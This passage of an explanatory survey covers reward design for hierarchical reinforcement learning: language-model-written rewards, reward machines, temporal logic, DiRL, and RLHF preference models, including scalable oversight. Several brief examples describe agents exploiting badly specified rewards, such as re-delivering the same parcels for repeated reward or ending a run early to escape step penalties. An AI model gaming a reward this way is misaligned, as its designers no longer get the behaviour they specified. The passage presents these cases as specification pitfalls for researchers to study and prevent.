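| No added reward | 20.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Flat, by language model | 12.50 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Hierarchical, by language model | 76.92 | 87.50 | 92.86 |
| Flat, by experts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| Hierarchical, by experts | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

When a language model wrote the rewards, the hierarchical ones did far better than the flat ones in every domain, but the percentages describe small numbers of policies. In Rescue World, 76.92% is 10 out of 13, because 11 of the 24 hierarchical candidates had already been excluded for faulty code or because the agent didn't finish the task. In Kitchen, 92.86% is 13 out of 14, and the flat reward's 10.00% is 1 out of 10. More of the flat candidates were excluded, with more code errors and a lower rate of task completion in all three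 domains.

The results for the low-level requirements depended on what information the state included. In Rescue World, 62.50% of policies trained with the language model's flat rewards scored perfectly on avoiding danger zones while carrying supplies, compared with 76.92% of those trained with hierarchical rewards. A flat reward can express this rule because the state includes whether the robot is carrying something.

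In iTHOR, the corresponding figures for avoiding the stool were 0% and 75%. Agents given the flat rewards did worse than agents given no added reward, with an average penalty of 35.20 instead of 23.38. Qian and colleagues explain that the flat rewards penalised closeness to the stool only when the agent picked up or put down an object, so the agent had no reason to avoid the stool on the way.

The experts' flat reward kept the iTHOR agent away from the stool on trips for both apples and eggs. Their hierarchical reward limited the detour to trips for eggs, as instructed. The extra detours did not visibly lower the average task reward, which was 27.61 for both agents after subtracting the scores for the two requirements from the total.

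### Did the flat rewards fail because they had to?

Examples of the code generated by the language model show errors caused by the missing history. One flat reward for Rescue World is supposed to add a bonus when the robot picks up the same type of object as it last delivered. The function has no access to the last delivery, so the code sets the last delivered type to −1, which matches no object, and the bonus is never added. The same function handles the danger zones correctly. A flat reward for iTHOR treats an apple as the last object placed whenever there is any apple in the sink, which is wrong if the agent has placed an apple and then an egg.

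However, the impossibility proof doesn't explain all the failures. Qian and colleagues say that flat rewards can't represent persistence in Rescue World, but their example map contains two objects of each type. After the first delivery, one object of that type and two of the other remain, so the state shows which type came first. A flat reward could penalise the robot for switching types at that point, and both persistent orders would then earn more than any other order.

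This trick depends on knowing how many objects there are at the start. Suppose one store has three red parcels and two blue, and another has two red and three blue. When two of each are left, the robot has just delivered a red parcel in the first store and a blue one in the second, so it should continue with red in the first and blue in the second. A separate flat reward for each store could express this persistence, but no single flat reward could express it in both. Abel and colleagues proved the general result that a task may be expressible in each of several environments without any one reward expressing it in all of them. A high-level reward that depends on the previous option works in both stores.

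Alternation in iTHOR is closer to the four-parcel proof, but even there a flat reward could favour one fixed order, such as apple, egg, apple, egg. Every policy that followed this order would get the highest score. The flat rewards' score of 0% therefore reflects how people and language models wrote them as well as what such rewards can express. A fixed order would be a poor translation of the instruction, however, because the instruction allows the agent to start with either object.

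Kitchen separates these explanations most clearly because its state shows which ingredients are already chopped, so a flat reward can express the whole requirement. The experts' flat reward produced the right order every time, but only one of the ten flat policies from the language model did. A high-level reward can refer directly to the option "chop onion", whereas a flat reward has to compute from coordinates which ingredient the agent is about to chop, and this is easy to get wrong. One flat reward that Qian and colleagues reproduce confuses rows with columns, so when the agent moves up, the code checks the square to its left.

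The advantage in Kitchen therefore comes from having options that match the words in the instruction. A newer language model might narrow this gap by making fewer coordinate errors, but it couldn't remove the limit on alternation without changing the state or settling on one order.

### What people saw in the agents' behaviour

The scores in the table come from rewards that Qian and colleagues wrote to measure each requirement. To check the scores against human judgement, they showed videos of agents from Rescue World and Kitchen to 40 people recruited online, and kept the answers of 30 who passed the attention checks, 15 for each domain. The participants read the requirements and rated how well each agent followed them, from 1 to 5, without knowing which kind of reward had trained it.

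In Rescue World, agents with hierarchical rewards had an average rating of 4.76 for persistence, compared with 2.42 for agents with flat rewards. Ratings for avoiding danger zones were similar, and overall ratings were 4.64 for hierarchical rewards and 3.46 for flat ones. The difference was larger for chopping order in Kitchen, at 4.47 against 1.70. An agent can deliver supplies in the right order by luck, but it rarely chops vegetables in the right order that way.

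These ratings confirm that ordinary people can see the difference in behaviour. The participants saw only agents that had completed the task, so the ratings don't reflect how often each method failed to complete it. They also judged requirements that the researchers had written, so the study doesn't show whether people could use L2HR to specify what they themselves wanted.

### What the comparison leaves out

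In Rescue World and iTHOR, L2HR received separate instructions for the manager and worker, while the flat method received both in one description and had to combine them in one function. Some of L2HR's advantage there may come from the researchers having divided the instructions for it. This can't explain the result in Kitchen, which had only one requirement, although L2HR still had a list of options that the flat method lacked.

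The experiments also didn't test a flat reward with the last delivery added to the state. Testing this in Rescue World and iTHOR would separate the benefit of remembering the last delivery from the benefit of having two levels. If the flat method did as well as L2HR, a designer who already had a flat agent could add one variable to its state instead of building a hierarchy.

All three domains are simulated, and even the longest of the eight-subtask jobs takes only about 240 steps, compared with 2,000 for the warehouse robot. More importantly, the researchers supplied the options. A designer can reward the choice of "fetch blue" after "deliver red" only if the agent has options with those meanings. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that finding suitable options remains a central difficulty and suggest addressing it together with reward design.

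## How can the order of steps be written as a formal specification?

A reward that depends on the previous option can make the parcel robot alternate colours, but it cannot enforce a rule that depends on earlier events. A reward machine can enforce such a rule because it is a finite automaton, a set of nodes joined by arrows, that tracks which events have occurred and gives reward accordingly. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller account and points out that somebody has to program every reward function, yet the agent usually sees only the function's numerical output. An agent that could also see the stages of the task might learn it faster.

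### A machine for the key, the store and the parcel

Suppose the store is locked. The robot has to pick up a key, open the store and deliver one parcel to the bay. If it steps on the wet floor while carrying the parcel, the run ends in failure.

The designer first chooses the events that matter and writes a labelling function. This function takes a state, an action and the next state, and returns the events that occurred in that step. Four events are enough here: "key picked up", "store opened", "parcel delivered" and "wet step with parcel". On most steps the function returns nothing. The designer then lists the machine's nodes and the events that move it from one to another.

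| Node | Event | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs key | Key picked up | Has key | 0 |
| Has key | Store opened | Store open | 0 |
| Store open | Parcel delivered | Done (run ends) | 1 |
| Store open | Wet step with parcel | Failed (run ends) | 0 |
| Any | Anything else | Same node | 0 |

In a successful run, the robot picks up the key, and the machine moves to "has key". The robot then drives through the wet patch, which triggers no event because the robot has no parcel yet. When the robot opens the store, the machine moves to "store open". The robot lifts a parcel, carries it around the wet patch and puts it down in the bay. The machine then moves to "done" and gives a reward of 1.

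A failed run can be identical to a successful one until the robot has lifted the parcel. If the robot then takes the direct route, entering the first wet cell moves the machine to "failed", and the run ends with a total reward of 0.

Failure carries no penalty, so an untrained robot has no reason to avoid parcels. It would have a reason if the designer penalised wet steps. The designer also doesn't have to weigh wet cells against extra steps, because any chance of a dry delivery is worth more than a certain failure. This works only while steps carry no penalty either. If each step carried a penalty of 1, a robot 250 steps from the bay could avoid most of the penalty for those steps by driving into the water and ending the run.

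### Why the reward becomes Markov again

The machine's reward depends on past events, so it isn't Markov in the environment state alone. It becomes Markov when the agent treats the environment state $s$ and the current node $u$ as a single state $(s,u)$, because the reward and the next node depend only on the current node and the events in the current step. Any standard learning algorithm can then use these pairs as its states.

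A machine that rewards alternating colours needs three nodes: "nothing delivered", "last was red" and "last was blue". Each delivery moves the machine to the node for the delivered colour and gives a reward of 1 if the colour has changed. The current node therefore records the last delivery, which a flat reward does not.

A reward machine can also handle the six-parcel task in which the last three deliveries must repeat the order of the first three, by keeping separate nodes for each order. But it has a finite number of nodes, so it can't count without limit. For example, no reward machine could check that a robot returns exactly as many trays as it took if the number of trays has no maximum. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that, in general, a machine can distinguish histories only by patterns that a finite set of regular expressions can describe. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement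 Learning* (2025) extends the formalism. The extension is named after pushdown automata, which add an unlimited stack of memory to a finite set of nodes.

The key-and-store machine adds no memory if the environment state already records whether the robot has the key and whether the store is open. The designer could then write the same reward as a flat function of the state, but the machine would still show the agent how the task divides into stages.

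### How an agent learns from the machine

Pairing states with nodes enlarges the problem. With 1,000 environment states and three nodes, the agent has 3,000 pairs to learn about, and ordinary learning updates one pair per step.

An agent that can read the reward machine can learn more from each step. Suppose the robot delivers a blue parcel when the last delivery was also blue, and receives no reward. The labelling function still labels the step as a blue delivery, so the agent can work out the reward it would have received from each node. From "last was red", the reward would have been 1. The agent therefore stores three experiences, one for each node, and learns about every node from every step. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines, or CRM. It works because the parcels and corridors behave the same way whichever node the machine is in.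 It helps little when the environment state already determines the node, as in the key-and-store task with the key recorded, because most of the added pairs of state and node can never occur.

A second method, hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), turns each arrow into an option. The option for the arrow from "needs key" to "has key" can start whenever the machine is in "needs key", and it ends when the machine leaves that node. Its worker receives the machine's reward plus a bonus for reaching the intended node, and the designer can add a penalty for reaching a different one. A manager, trained on the machine's reward alone, chooses among the arrows that leave the current node. Each option therefore matches a step in the specification, and the designer doesn't have to define it separately.

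A third method adds shaping rewards, calculated by treating the machine's nodes as a small decision problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shaped key-and-store machine gives a reward of 0.1 for every step the robot spends in "store open" and 1 for stepping into the water with the parcel. Rewarding the step into the water doesn't change which behaviour is best, because shaping adds 1 to the value of all three outcomes. Staying in "store open" for ever is also worth 1, since $0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + \dots = 1$, and a delivery is now worth 2.

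Ordinary learning on the pairs and CRM both converge to an optimal policy if the agent keeps a separate estimate for each action in each pair and tries every such combination infinitely often. Shaping also preserves the optimal policies. HRM may not converge to an optimal policy, because its workers get their bonus for reaching the next node quickly. Like the worker that left the room by the nearer door, they are at best recursively optimal. None of these guarantees covers agents that estimate values with neural networks.

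Toro Icarte and colleagues showed the effect with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, in a task where it had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps, for a reward of 1,000 per lap. By the end of training, agents trained with CRM completed nine laps and those trained with HRM about six, averaged over 20 runs. The HRM agents ran at full speed to each point and overshot it, while the CRM agents learned to brake before turning. An agent that learned on the pairs without either method did no better than random after 30 million steps.

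The ranking reversed when the robot had to reach a distant point past four markers and received its large reward only at the end. HRM reached the point in under 90 steps. CRM took 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. HRM workers received a bonus at every marker, and running at full speed was right for each stretch, so HRM lost little by ignoring what came next. Both methods need more computation per step than ordinary learning, because at each step HRM updates every arrow and CRM updates every node.

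### Specifications in temporal logic

Drawing a machine becomes laborious as rules accumulate. Combining the three working nodes of the key-and-store machine with the three nodes for alternation can take up to nine. Temporal logic lets a designer write each rule as a formula and join the formulas with "and". In linear temporal logic, the best-known version, $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point from now on" and $\mathbf{G}$ means "always from now on". Writing $k$, $o$, $d$ and $w$ for the four events, the key-and-store task becomes

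$$\mathbf{F}\bigl(k \land \mathbf{F}(o \land \mathbf{F}\,d)\bigr) \land \mathbf{G}\,\lnot w.$$

The first part requires the key, then the open store, then the delivery. The second forbids wet steps with the parcel.

*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) proposed reward machines as a common form into which programs could translate such languages. The designer writes a formula, and the agent learns from the resulting machine. But *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) points out that machines produced this way tend to give a reward only when the whole formula is satisfied. The agent then faces the same exploration problem as before, with a single reward after 2,000 steps.

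DiRL starts from a language with four constructions: achieve a condition, do one thing after another, do one thing or another, and keep a condition true throughout. Conditions refer to the current state, so to require that red and blue parcels alternate, the designer lists what the bay should contain at each stage. One branch is "one red", "one of each", "two red and one blue", "two of each", and the other swaps the colours. A robot that delivers red, blue, blue, red fails the first branch because the bay never contains two red and one blue, and fails the second because it began with red.

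DiRL turns the specification into a graph. Each point of the graph is a set of states in which some condition holds, and each edge is a subtask that takes the agent from one set to another while respecting any "throughout" condition. One policy per edge learns to complete that subtask. DiRL then searches for the path most likely to succeed, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. The cost of an edge $e$ is

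$$c(e) = -\log P(e),$$

where $P(e)$ is the measured probability that the edge's policy succeeds. Adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

Suppose the robot can collect a key from the front desk or from the guard's room. It reaches the key at the desk 90% of the time, but then gets to the store and opens it only 50% of the time, because the corridor from the desk to the store is often blocked. For the guard's room, the figures are 70% and 80%. A manager that looked only one step ahead would choose the desk. DiRL compares the chances of completing both steps, which are $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ for the desk and $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ for the guard's room, and chooses the guard's room.

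The algorithm trains each policy only when the search needs it, and starts the training from the exit states in which the earlier policies actually leave the agent. This avoids training a later policy on situations that the earlier ones never produce. Earlier policies don't learn to end in states that are convenient for the next one, though, because each policy maximises only its own chance of success. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the agent satisfies the specification with at least the probability calculated for the chosen path. The true probability can be higher because a run may satisfy the specification without following that path.

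They tested DiRL in a simulated building of 16 rooms, with five specifications of increasing length. A full segment required the agent to reach the diagonally opposite room through either of two corner rooms while avoiding obstacles, and the longest specification had four segments in a row. Averaged over ten runs, DiRL learned to satisfy all five with high probability, and the experience it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph. None of the other methods, including HRM and an earlier reward-machine method with hand-written machines, scaled beyond one segment. The researchers suggest that the others failed because they learn the high-level choices by trial and error instead of planning them.

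DiRL assumes a simulator that can restart from any state the agent has visited, which a warehouse robot doesn't have. It also commits to one path before the run begins, so its agent can't wait until it sees the shelves to choose which colour to visit first. This is a problem if the red shelf is blocked on some mornings and the blue shelf on others.

### Restricting the agent instead of paying it

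Reward machines and DiRL discourage the agent from breaking the rules but still allow it to. Hierarchies of abstract machines, which Ronald Parr and Stuart Russell proposed in 1997, prevent the agent from breaking them. The designer writes a partial program that can act, call another program, stop, or reach a choice point, where the agent chooses among several ways to continue. The agent learns only what to do at these choice points, using the task reward.

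For the parcel robot, the program could call "get key", "open store" and "deliver" in that order. Inside "deliver", it could offer every move except those that lead onto the wet patch. Even an untrained robot would then follow the order and stay off the wet patch. With a reward machine, the robot has to step onto the patch many times before it learns to avoid it, and it may still step there occasionally after training.

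A partial program can also rule out good behaviour, and the agent cannot discover this through training. At most, it can learn the best policy that fits the program, which is Dietterich's hierarchical optimality. If a pallet blocks the dry way round, the robot waits in front of it for ever, whereas a robot with a modest penalty for wet steps would eventually cross the water. The program also restricts the robot's choices but not their results, so a robot that skids can still end up in the water.

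### Who defines the events?

Every formal rule depends on somebody defining its terms. The alternation machine gives a reward of 1 for each delivery that changes colour. If "delivered" means only that the robot has put a parcel down in the bay, the robot can repeatedly remove and return the same red and blue parcels in turn, earning a reward each time. The fault would lie in the labelling function, since the machine itself is correct. Qian and colleagues also observe that research on reward machines has focused more on using a known reward structure to speed up learning than on how people might specify that structure.

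Language models can now write much of the specification. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a model takes a task description and a picture of the environment and produces the reward machine, Python code for the labelling function, and a written instruction for each node, such as "pick up the blue key". A second model criticises the result over several rounds, and a person may correct it. The agent's policy receives a numerical encoding of the current node's instruction, so what it learns about picking up a blue key also helps with a red one.

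In results averaged over three runs, an agent using machines written by GPT-4o solved three difficult gridworld tasks involving keys, doors and blocked paths. An ordinary flat agent, a flat agent with a curiosity bonus and a language model acting directly made no progress. This is good evidence that the generated machines break a task into useful stages. It is weaker evidence about specification, because the environment enforces the order of steps in these tasks. For example, a locked door stays shut until the agent has the key. A machine that left out a requirement such as "keep off the wet floor" could have scored as well.

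Creus Castanver and colleagues also had open models of various sizes write machines for 1,000 tasks, and larger models produced correct ones more often. One of the models was better at writing the machine's structure than at writing the code that detects its events. Another language model judged correctness, so it may have marked some machines as correct because it would make the same mistakes.

### When the detectors make mistakes

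Even a well-defined event can be hard to detect. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of an agent looking for coffee in a grid of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. Its sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. Of 10,800 readings spread evenly over the grid, 200 come from cells with coffee, and the sensor correctly reports coffee in 198 of them. The other 10,600 readings produce 106 false alarms. When the sensor reports coffee, it is therefore right only $198/304$, or 65%, of the time.

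Errors also accumulate over a long task. If the parcel robot's detector for wet steps has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each dry step, the chance of no false alarms on a dry trip of 270 steps is $0.99^{270}$, or about 7%. The machine would wrongly end about 93% of perfect deliveries of this length in failure.

Parac and colleagues propose Prob-IRM, which keeps a probability for each node instead of assuming that the machine is in a particular one. It also learns the machine from experience. It draws several plausible sequences of events from each uncertain record and looks for a simple machine that explains most of them, giving less weight to doubtful ones. When a run doesn't seem to fit the current machine, it learns a new one. They report that agents trained this way did about as well as those with handwritten machines, and better than those that used a recurrent neural network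 as their memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) addresses a different problem, noisy rewards.

Prob-IRM assumes that the agent always knows for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded, perhaps because a person is watching. In the wet floor example, that person would have to notice every wet step, which is what the detector was meant to do. Learning the machine means the designer doesn't have to draw it, but somebody still has to recognise good and bad runs.

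### Requirements that are matters of degree

A logical formula is either satisfied or not. If the formula requires an agent to stay dry, an agent that maximises its probability of satisfying it has no reason to prefer one wet step to ten, since both break the rule. The agent also has no reason to finish in 2,000 steps instead of 20,000 if the formula doesn't mention time.

Jothimurugan and colleagues attach numbers to conditions to give the workers more frequent rewards. For instance, the condition "near point $g$" has the value 1 minus the distance to $g$, and counts as satisfied when the value is above 0. The value of "A and B" is the smaller of the two values, and that of "A or B" is the larger. If "near the bay" has a value of 0.2 and "clear of the patch" has a value of 0.9, the combination has a value of 0.2. Moving further from the patch doesn't raise that value, so these numbers can't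 specify how much extra distance is worth travelling for a drier route.

Each node of a reward machine may use any reward function, so the designer could replace "failed" with a small penalty for every step and a larger one for each wet step taken with the parcel. The reward machine does not determine the sizes of these penalties, so the designer has to choose them, as with any other reward.

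## How can human preferences about intermediate behaviour be learned?

Few people could say how large the penalty for a wet step should be, but most could watch two deliveries and say which was better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) collects such comparisons, estimates a reward that would explain them, and trains the agent on that estimate.

### From comparisons to a reward

The usual method assumes that people tend to prefer the behaviour with the higher total reward, but sometimes choose the other one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the probability of each choice. If $R(\sigma_1)$ and $R(\sigma_2)$ are the total rewards of two segments of behaviour, a person prefers the first with probability

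$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2))}}.$$

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The learning program adjusts the reward to maximize the probability of the choices people made.

Suppose the warehouse robot receives a reward of −0.1 for each step, and the designer wants to find the penalty $w$ for each wet cell. The direct trip takes 250 steps and crosses ten wet cells, for a total reward of $-25 - 10w$. The dry trip takes 270 steps, for a total of −27, so it is better by $10w - 2$. If people choose the dry trip 88% of the time, this difference should be 2, so $w = 0.4$.

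The estimate depends on people disagreeing. If everyone chose the dry trip every time, a larger penalty would always fit the data slightly better, so the comparisons would set no upper limit on the penalty's size.

Comparing whole runs is harder, because a person would have to watch two runs of 2,000 steps and then give a single answer. If one run alternated colours but went through the water, and the other stayed dry but got the order wrong, the program would learn little about either requirement from that answer. A hierarchy gives people shorter things to judge. They can watch one delivery to judge how the robot carries a parcel, and read an outline of eight choices to judge the order. With a reward of 1 for each change of colour, RBRB earns 1 more than RBBR, so the model predicts that people will prefer RBRB 73% of the time. The program can learn this reward from outlines as long as the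 reward can depend on the previous option.

### Summarising books in pieces

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising work that is too long or too specialised for people to check easily. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trace the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and others. In 2018, Christiano and others, and separately Leike and others, proposed dividing such work into parts that people could judge. Wu and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied this idea to whole novels.

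Wu and colleagues trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to summarise books in stages. A simple program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined groups of summaries for the model to summarise, and this repeated until one summary remained. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of summaries of the same text. The researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to train the summariser. At the upper levels, people compared summaries of summaries, so they didn't have to read the book. The researchers estimate that each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much to collect from people who had read the whole book.

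The model produced sensible summaries of entire books, but only about 5% were as good as summaries written by people. Many omitted important details or missed the broader context. One likely reason is that each summary was rewarded separately, and no reward passed between levels. A model summarising chapter 2 lost no reward by leaving out a letter that became important in chapter 30. The worker that left a room by the nearer door had the same problem, because its reward did not depend on what came next. The model did see earlier summaries from the same level, but these covered only what had already happened.

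The levels also affected each other's training, because the upper levels took the lower levels' output as input. Wu and colleagues therefore started training on the opening passages, then added the summary that combined them, and later moved to the whole book. Further training on passages generally improved the summaries one level up, although the researchers didn't measure this systematically.

The division also made mistakes easier to investigate, because a person could trace a strange claim in the final summary back through the intermediate summaries to the original passage. But books are unusually easy to divide, since the program only had to cut them by length and every part was the same kind of task. Wu and colleagues say it is an open question how many natural tasks can be divided this way.

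### When ratings of the parts are enough

In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Lipton (2024) asked what an agent can learn if people can judge only short pieces of behaviour. In their model, a manager makes $H_h$ choices, and a worker takes $H_l$ steps to carry out each one. People can give reliable feedback on at most $H_h$ or $H_l$ steps, whichever is larger. The warehouse robot has 8 choices of about 250 steps each, so people would judge at most 250 of its 2,000 steps at once. Yan and Lipton's example is an essay in which the manager chooses the arguments and the worker writes them out.

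They first consider numerical ratings. A person watches the worker carry out one subtask and gives each step a reward between 0 and 1. A worker trained only on these ratings might drive smoothly and stay dry but finish in a dead end, where the manager can do nothing useful next. Yan and Lipton therefore add a bonus $\kappa$ for finishing in the goal state $g$ that the manager chose:

$$r_l = r + \kappa \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{last step, and the state is } g].$$

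They set the bonus $\kappa$ to at least $2H_hH_l$, which is 4,000 for the robot. The ratings for an entire run can add up to at most 2,000, so even the best-rated driving cannot make up for missing the goal. A worker that reaches the goal 99% of the time receives on average 40 less in bonuses per subtask than one that always reaches it. If two workers always reach the goal, the one with the higher ratings scores higher.

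The bonus also makes the manager's problem more stable. The manager plans as if each subtask will end in its goal state, so it doesn't have to estimate where a worker whose behaviour is still changing will end up. It scores each subtask by adding the average rating so far, an allowance for uncertainty that shrinks with practice, and the value of continuing from the goal state. It then chooses the subtask with the highest score. The allowance makes the manager try subtasks it knows little about.

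Yan and Lipton prove that this method needs no human feedback on the manager's choices. The agent's total regret is at most the sum of the regrets from learning the individual subtasks, apart from logarithmic factors and a term for random variation. Errors in different subtasks therefore add up instead of multiplying. With a standard learning algorithm for the workers, average regret per run over $K$ runs falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

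An agent needs less feedback when subtasks repeat. If it knows that 20 aisles are equivalent, it can combine their ratings, which lowers the upper bound on regret by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$ (about 4.5) compared with learning each aisle separately.

The result depends on people using the same scale for every subtask. If they rate the robot's fetching generously and its deliveries strictly, the totals the manager uses will overvalue fetching relative to delivery. The ratings are also a flat reward, so they can't favour both alternating orders unless the state records the last delivery.

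### Why comparisons of the parts may not be enough

People often find it easier to compare two attempts than to rate either one. But comparing attempts at the same goal does not show whether the goal was worth choosing.

Suppose the robot can take parcels to the bay (goal A) or leave them by a side door (goal B). In one world, customers are waiting at the side door. In the other, the parcels block a fire exit. The robot has a careless and a careful way of doing each job, with these values:

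| Goal | Customers are waiting | Parcels block the exit |
|---|---|---|
| A: careless, careful | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| B: careless, careful | 11, 12 | −9, −8 |
| Better goal | B, by 10 | A, by 10 |

Within each goal, the careful attempt is better by 1, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time in both worlds. From a million such comparisons, the robot would learn to be careful but not which world it was in. It would lose 10 if it chose A when customers were waiting or B when the parcels blocked the exit. Choosing by coin flip would lose 5 on average in either world.

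Yan and Lipton use the same kind of construction to prove that comparisons made only within goals can leave regret that doesn't shrink with more data. Numerical ratings avoid this because a rating of 12 or −8 can be compared directly with a 2. With preferences, somebody has to compare the goals themselves, or plans that contain different goals.

Comparing attempts at the same goal is sometimes enough, because different subtasks may share the same reward. Yan and Lipton assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps and wet cells. If these are the only features that matter, the agent can learn their weights from comparisons between deliveries and then use them to evaluate whole plans. But every attempt at B leaves parcels at the side door, so the effect of leaving them there cancels out when those attempts are compared.

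Using comparisons also makes the goal bonus harder to set. The designer can't add 4,000 to the ratings, because the agent receives no ratings. Yan and Lipton assume that the designer can instruct people to give enough weight to reaching the goal. They don't test how well people would follow such an instruction.

### Judging a plan before the workers are ready

A person comparing plans has to assume something about how well the workers will carry them out. Suppose the quickest route to the store is through a narrow aisle, but the current worker hits a shelf on half its attempts. Using the aisle is a bad plan for this worker, even though it would be excellent if the worker made no mistakes.

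Yan and Lipton analyse both ways of judging such a plan. Under *current feedback*, the person judges the plan as the workers would currently execute it, so they must know how well every worker performs and update that knowledge as the workers improve. Under *idealised feedback*, the person assumes that each subtask will go perfectly. This is easier, but the learning program then pairs judgements about perfect execution with the results of imperfect execution.

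The table shows how Yan and Lipton's upper limits on the final error depend on the number of subtask comparisons, $N_l$, and the number of plan comparisons, $N_h$. It leaves out constants, as well as errors in the simulator their algorithm uses.

| Feedback | Limit on error shrinks as |
|---|---|
| Subtask comparisons, where these are sufficient | $N_l^{-1/2}$ |
| Subtask comparisons and current feedback on plans | $N_l^{-1/2} + N_h^{-1/2}$ |
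| Subtask comparisons and idealised feedback on plans | $N_l^{-1/4} + N_h^{-1/2}$ |

With 10,000 subtask comparisons, the first term is 0.01 for current feedback and 0.1 for idealised feedback. Halving it takes four times as many comparisons with current feedback and sixteen times as many with idealised feedback. Collecting more plan comparisons doesn't remove the mismatch, because people make them assuming a perfect worker. Better workers reduce the mismatch, so the term depends on the number of subtask comparisons. When subtask comparisons are sufficient, Yan and Lipton recommend using no plan comparisons.

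These limits are worst-case guarantees, not measurements of how people behave. They also rest on the assumption that, from any state where the manager may choose a goal, some worker could reach that goal within the allotted steps with probability 1. A robot whose wheels slip on a wet floor may not meet this condition.

The goals also have to be well chosen. Yan and Lipton measure regret against the best agent that uses the designer's goals, so if all of those goals involve crossing the water, the agent can have low regret and still get every parcel wet. They show that an agent can choose among several sets of goals by treating each set as an option to try, but somebody still has to propose a good set.

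### What a short segment leaves out

A short segment usually ends before all its consequences are visible. When people compare two segments, they may be judging what happened during them or what is likely to happen next. In the usual version of the Bradley–Terry model, preferences depend only on the reward collected during each segment, or its partial return.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two fast-moving cars. One is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the segment ends. The other avoids a crash and only scrapes the wall. The first car has the higher partial return because its segment ends before the crash is penalised, but most people would probably prefer the second car's driving.

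Knox and colleagues propose that people judge segments by regret. Here, this means how far the decisions in a single segment fall short of the best possible ones. If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, a segment that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in $s_k$ has regret

$$V^*(s_0) - \left(r_1 + \dots + r_k + V^*(s_k)\right),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent can still collect from state $s$. The preference formula stays the same, except that the segment with the lower regret is now more likely to win.

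Suppose the warehouse robot is 100 steps from the bay, and each step costs 1. In one segment, it moves ten steps towards the bay. In another, it moves ten steps away. Both have a partial return of −10, so the usual model expects people to choose between them at random. Their regrets are

$$-100 - (-10 - 90) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -100 - (-10 - 110) = 20.$$

The regret model predicts that people will almost always prefer the robot that moves towards the bay.

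A program that assumes partial return can also learn a badly wrong reward from good answers. Suppose it adds 2 to the reward for every step, which changes a reward of -1 into a reward of +1. If the two segments in each comparison have the same length, this adds the same amount to both, and the predicted preferences don't change. But a robot that receives a reward of +1 for every step has a reason never to finish the job. Knox and colleagues prove that partial return can fail to identify a suitable reward in several situations, including tasks where runs can vary in length. They also prove that unlimited comparisons generated according to regret identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one.

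These proofs describe what a program could learn if people followed each model. To see which model people follow, Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a gridworld. The regret model predicted the choices better, and rewards learned with it tended to produce better policies. This supports the regret model in a setting where people can recognise a good move. It may work less well for a task the judge doesn't understand, because it assumes people can tell good decisions from bad ones.

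The models also treat luck differently. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues expect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) examines whether people can be influenced to match the model that the program assumes. According to the paper, partial return remains attractive because it makes a reward simpler to learn. With regret, the program must re-estimate the best achievable values whenever its estimate of the reward changes.

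Using the wrong preference model changes the meaning of what the program learns. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the case in which people judge by regret but the program assumes partial return. The program then mistakes an action's advantage, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one, for its reward. In the original two-door room, leaving by the far door has an advantage of 0 and leaving by the near door −6. A robot trained on these numbers chooses correctly until the goal moves next to the near door. It then keeps using the far door, like the worker with the fixed bonus.

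Dividing a task at its subgoals can remove much of this ambiguity. If two deliveries start in the same place and end with the robot and parcel in the same place, $V^*(s_0)$ and $V^*(s_k)$ are equal for both and cancel in the comparison. Partial return and regret then rank the two deliveries the same way, provided actions have predictable results. These terms may not cancel for segments cut every 50 steps or for attempts at different goals, because those often end in different states.

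### Preferences for the manager's choices

Three methods from 2024 apply preference learning to the manager and train the worker to reach whatever subgoals it receives. Their main purpose is to speed up learning, and most of the preferences they used came from programs instead of people.

*MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) shows a person two subgoals chosen by the manager and asks which would be more useful for reaching the final goal. The answers train a reward model, which is used to train the manager. The worker doesn't use this model, so errors in people's judgements can't directly change how its success is measured.

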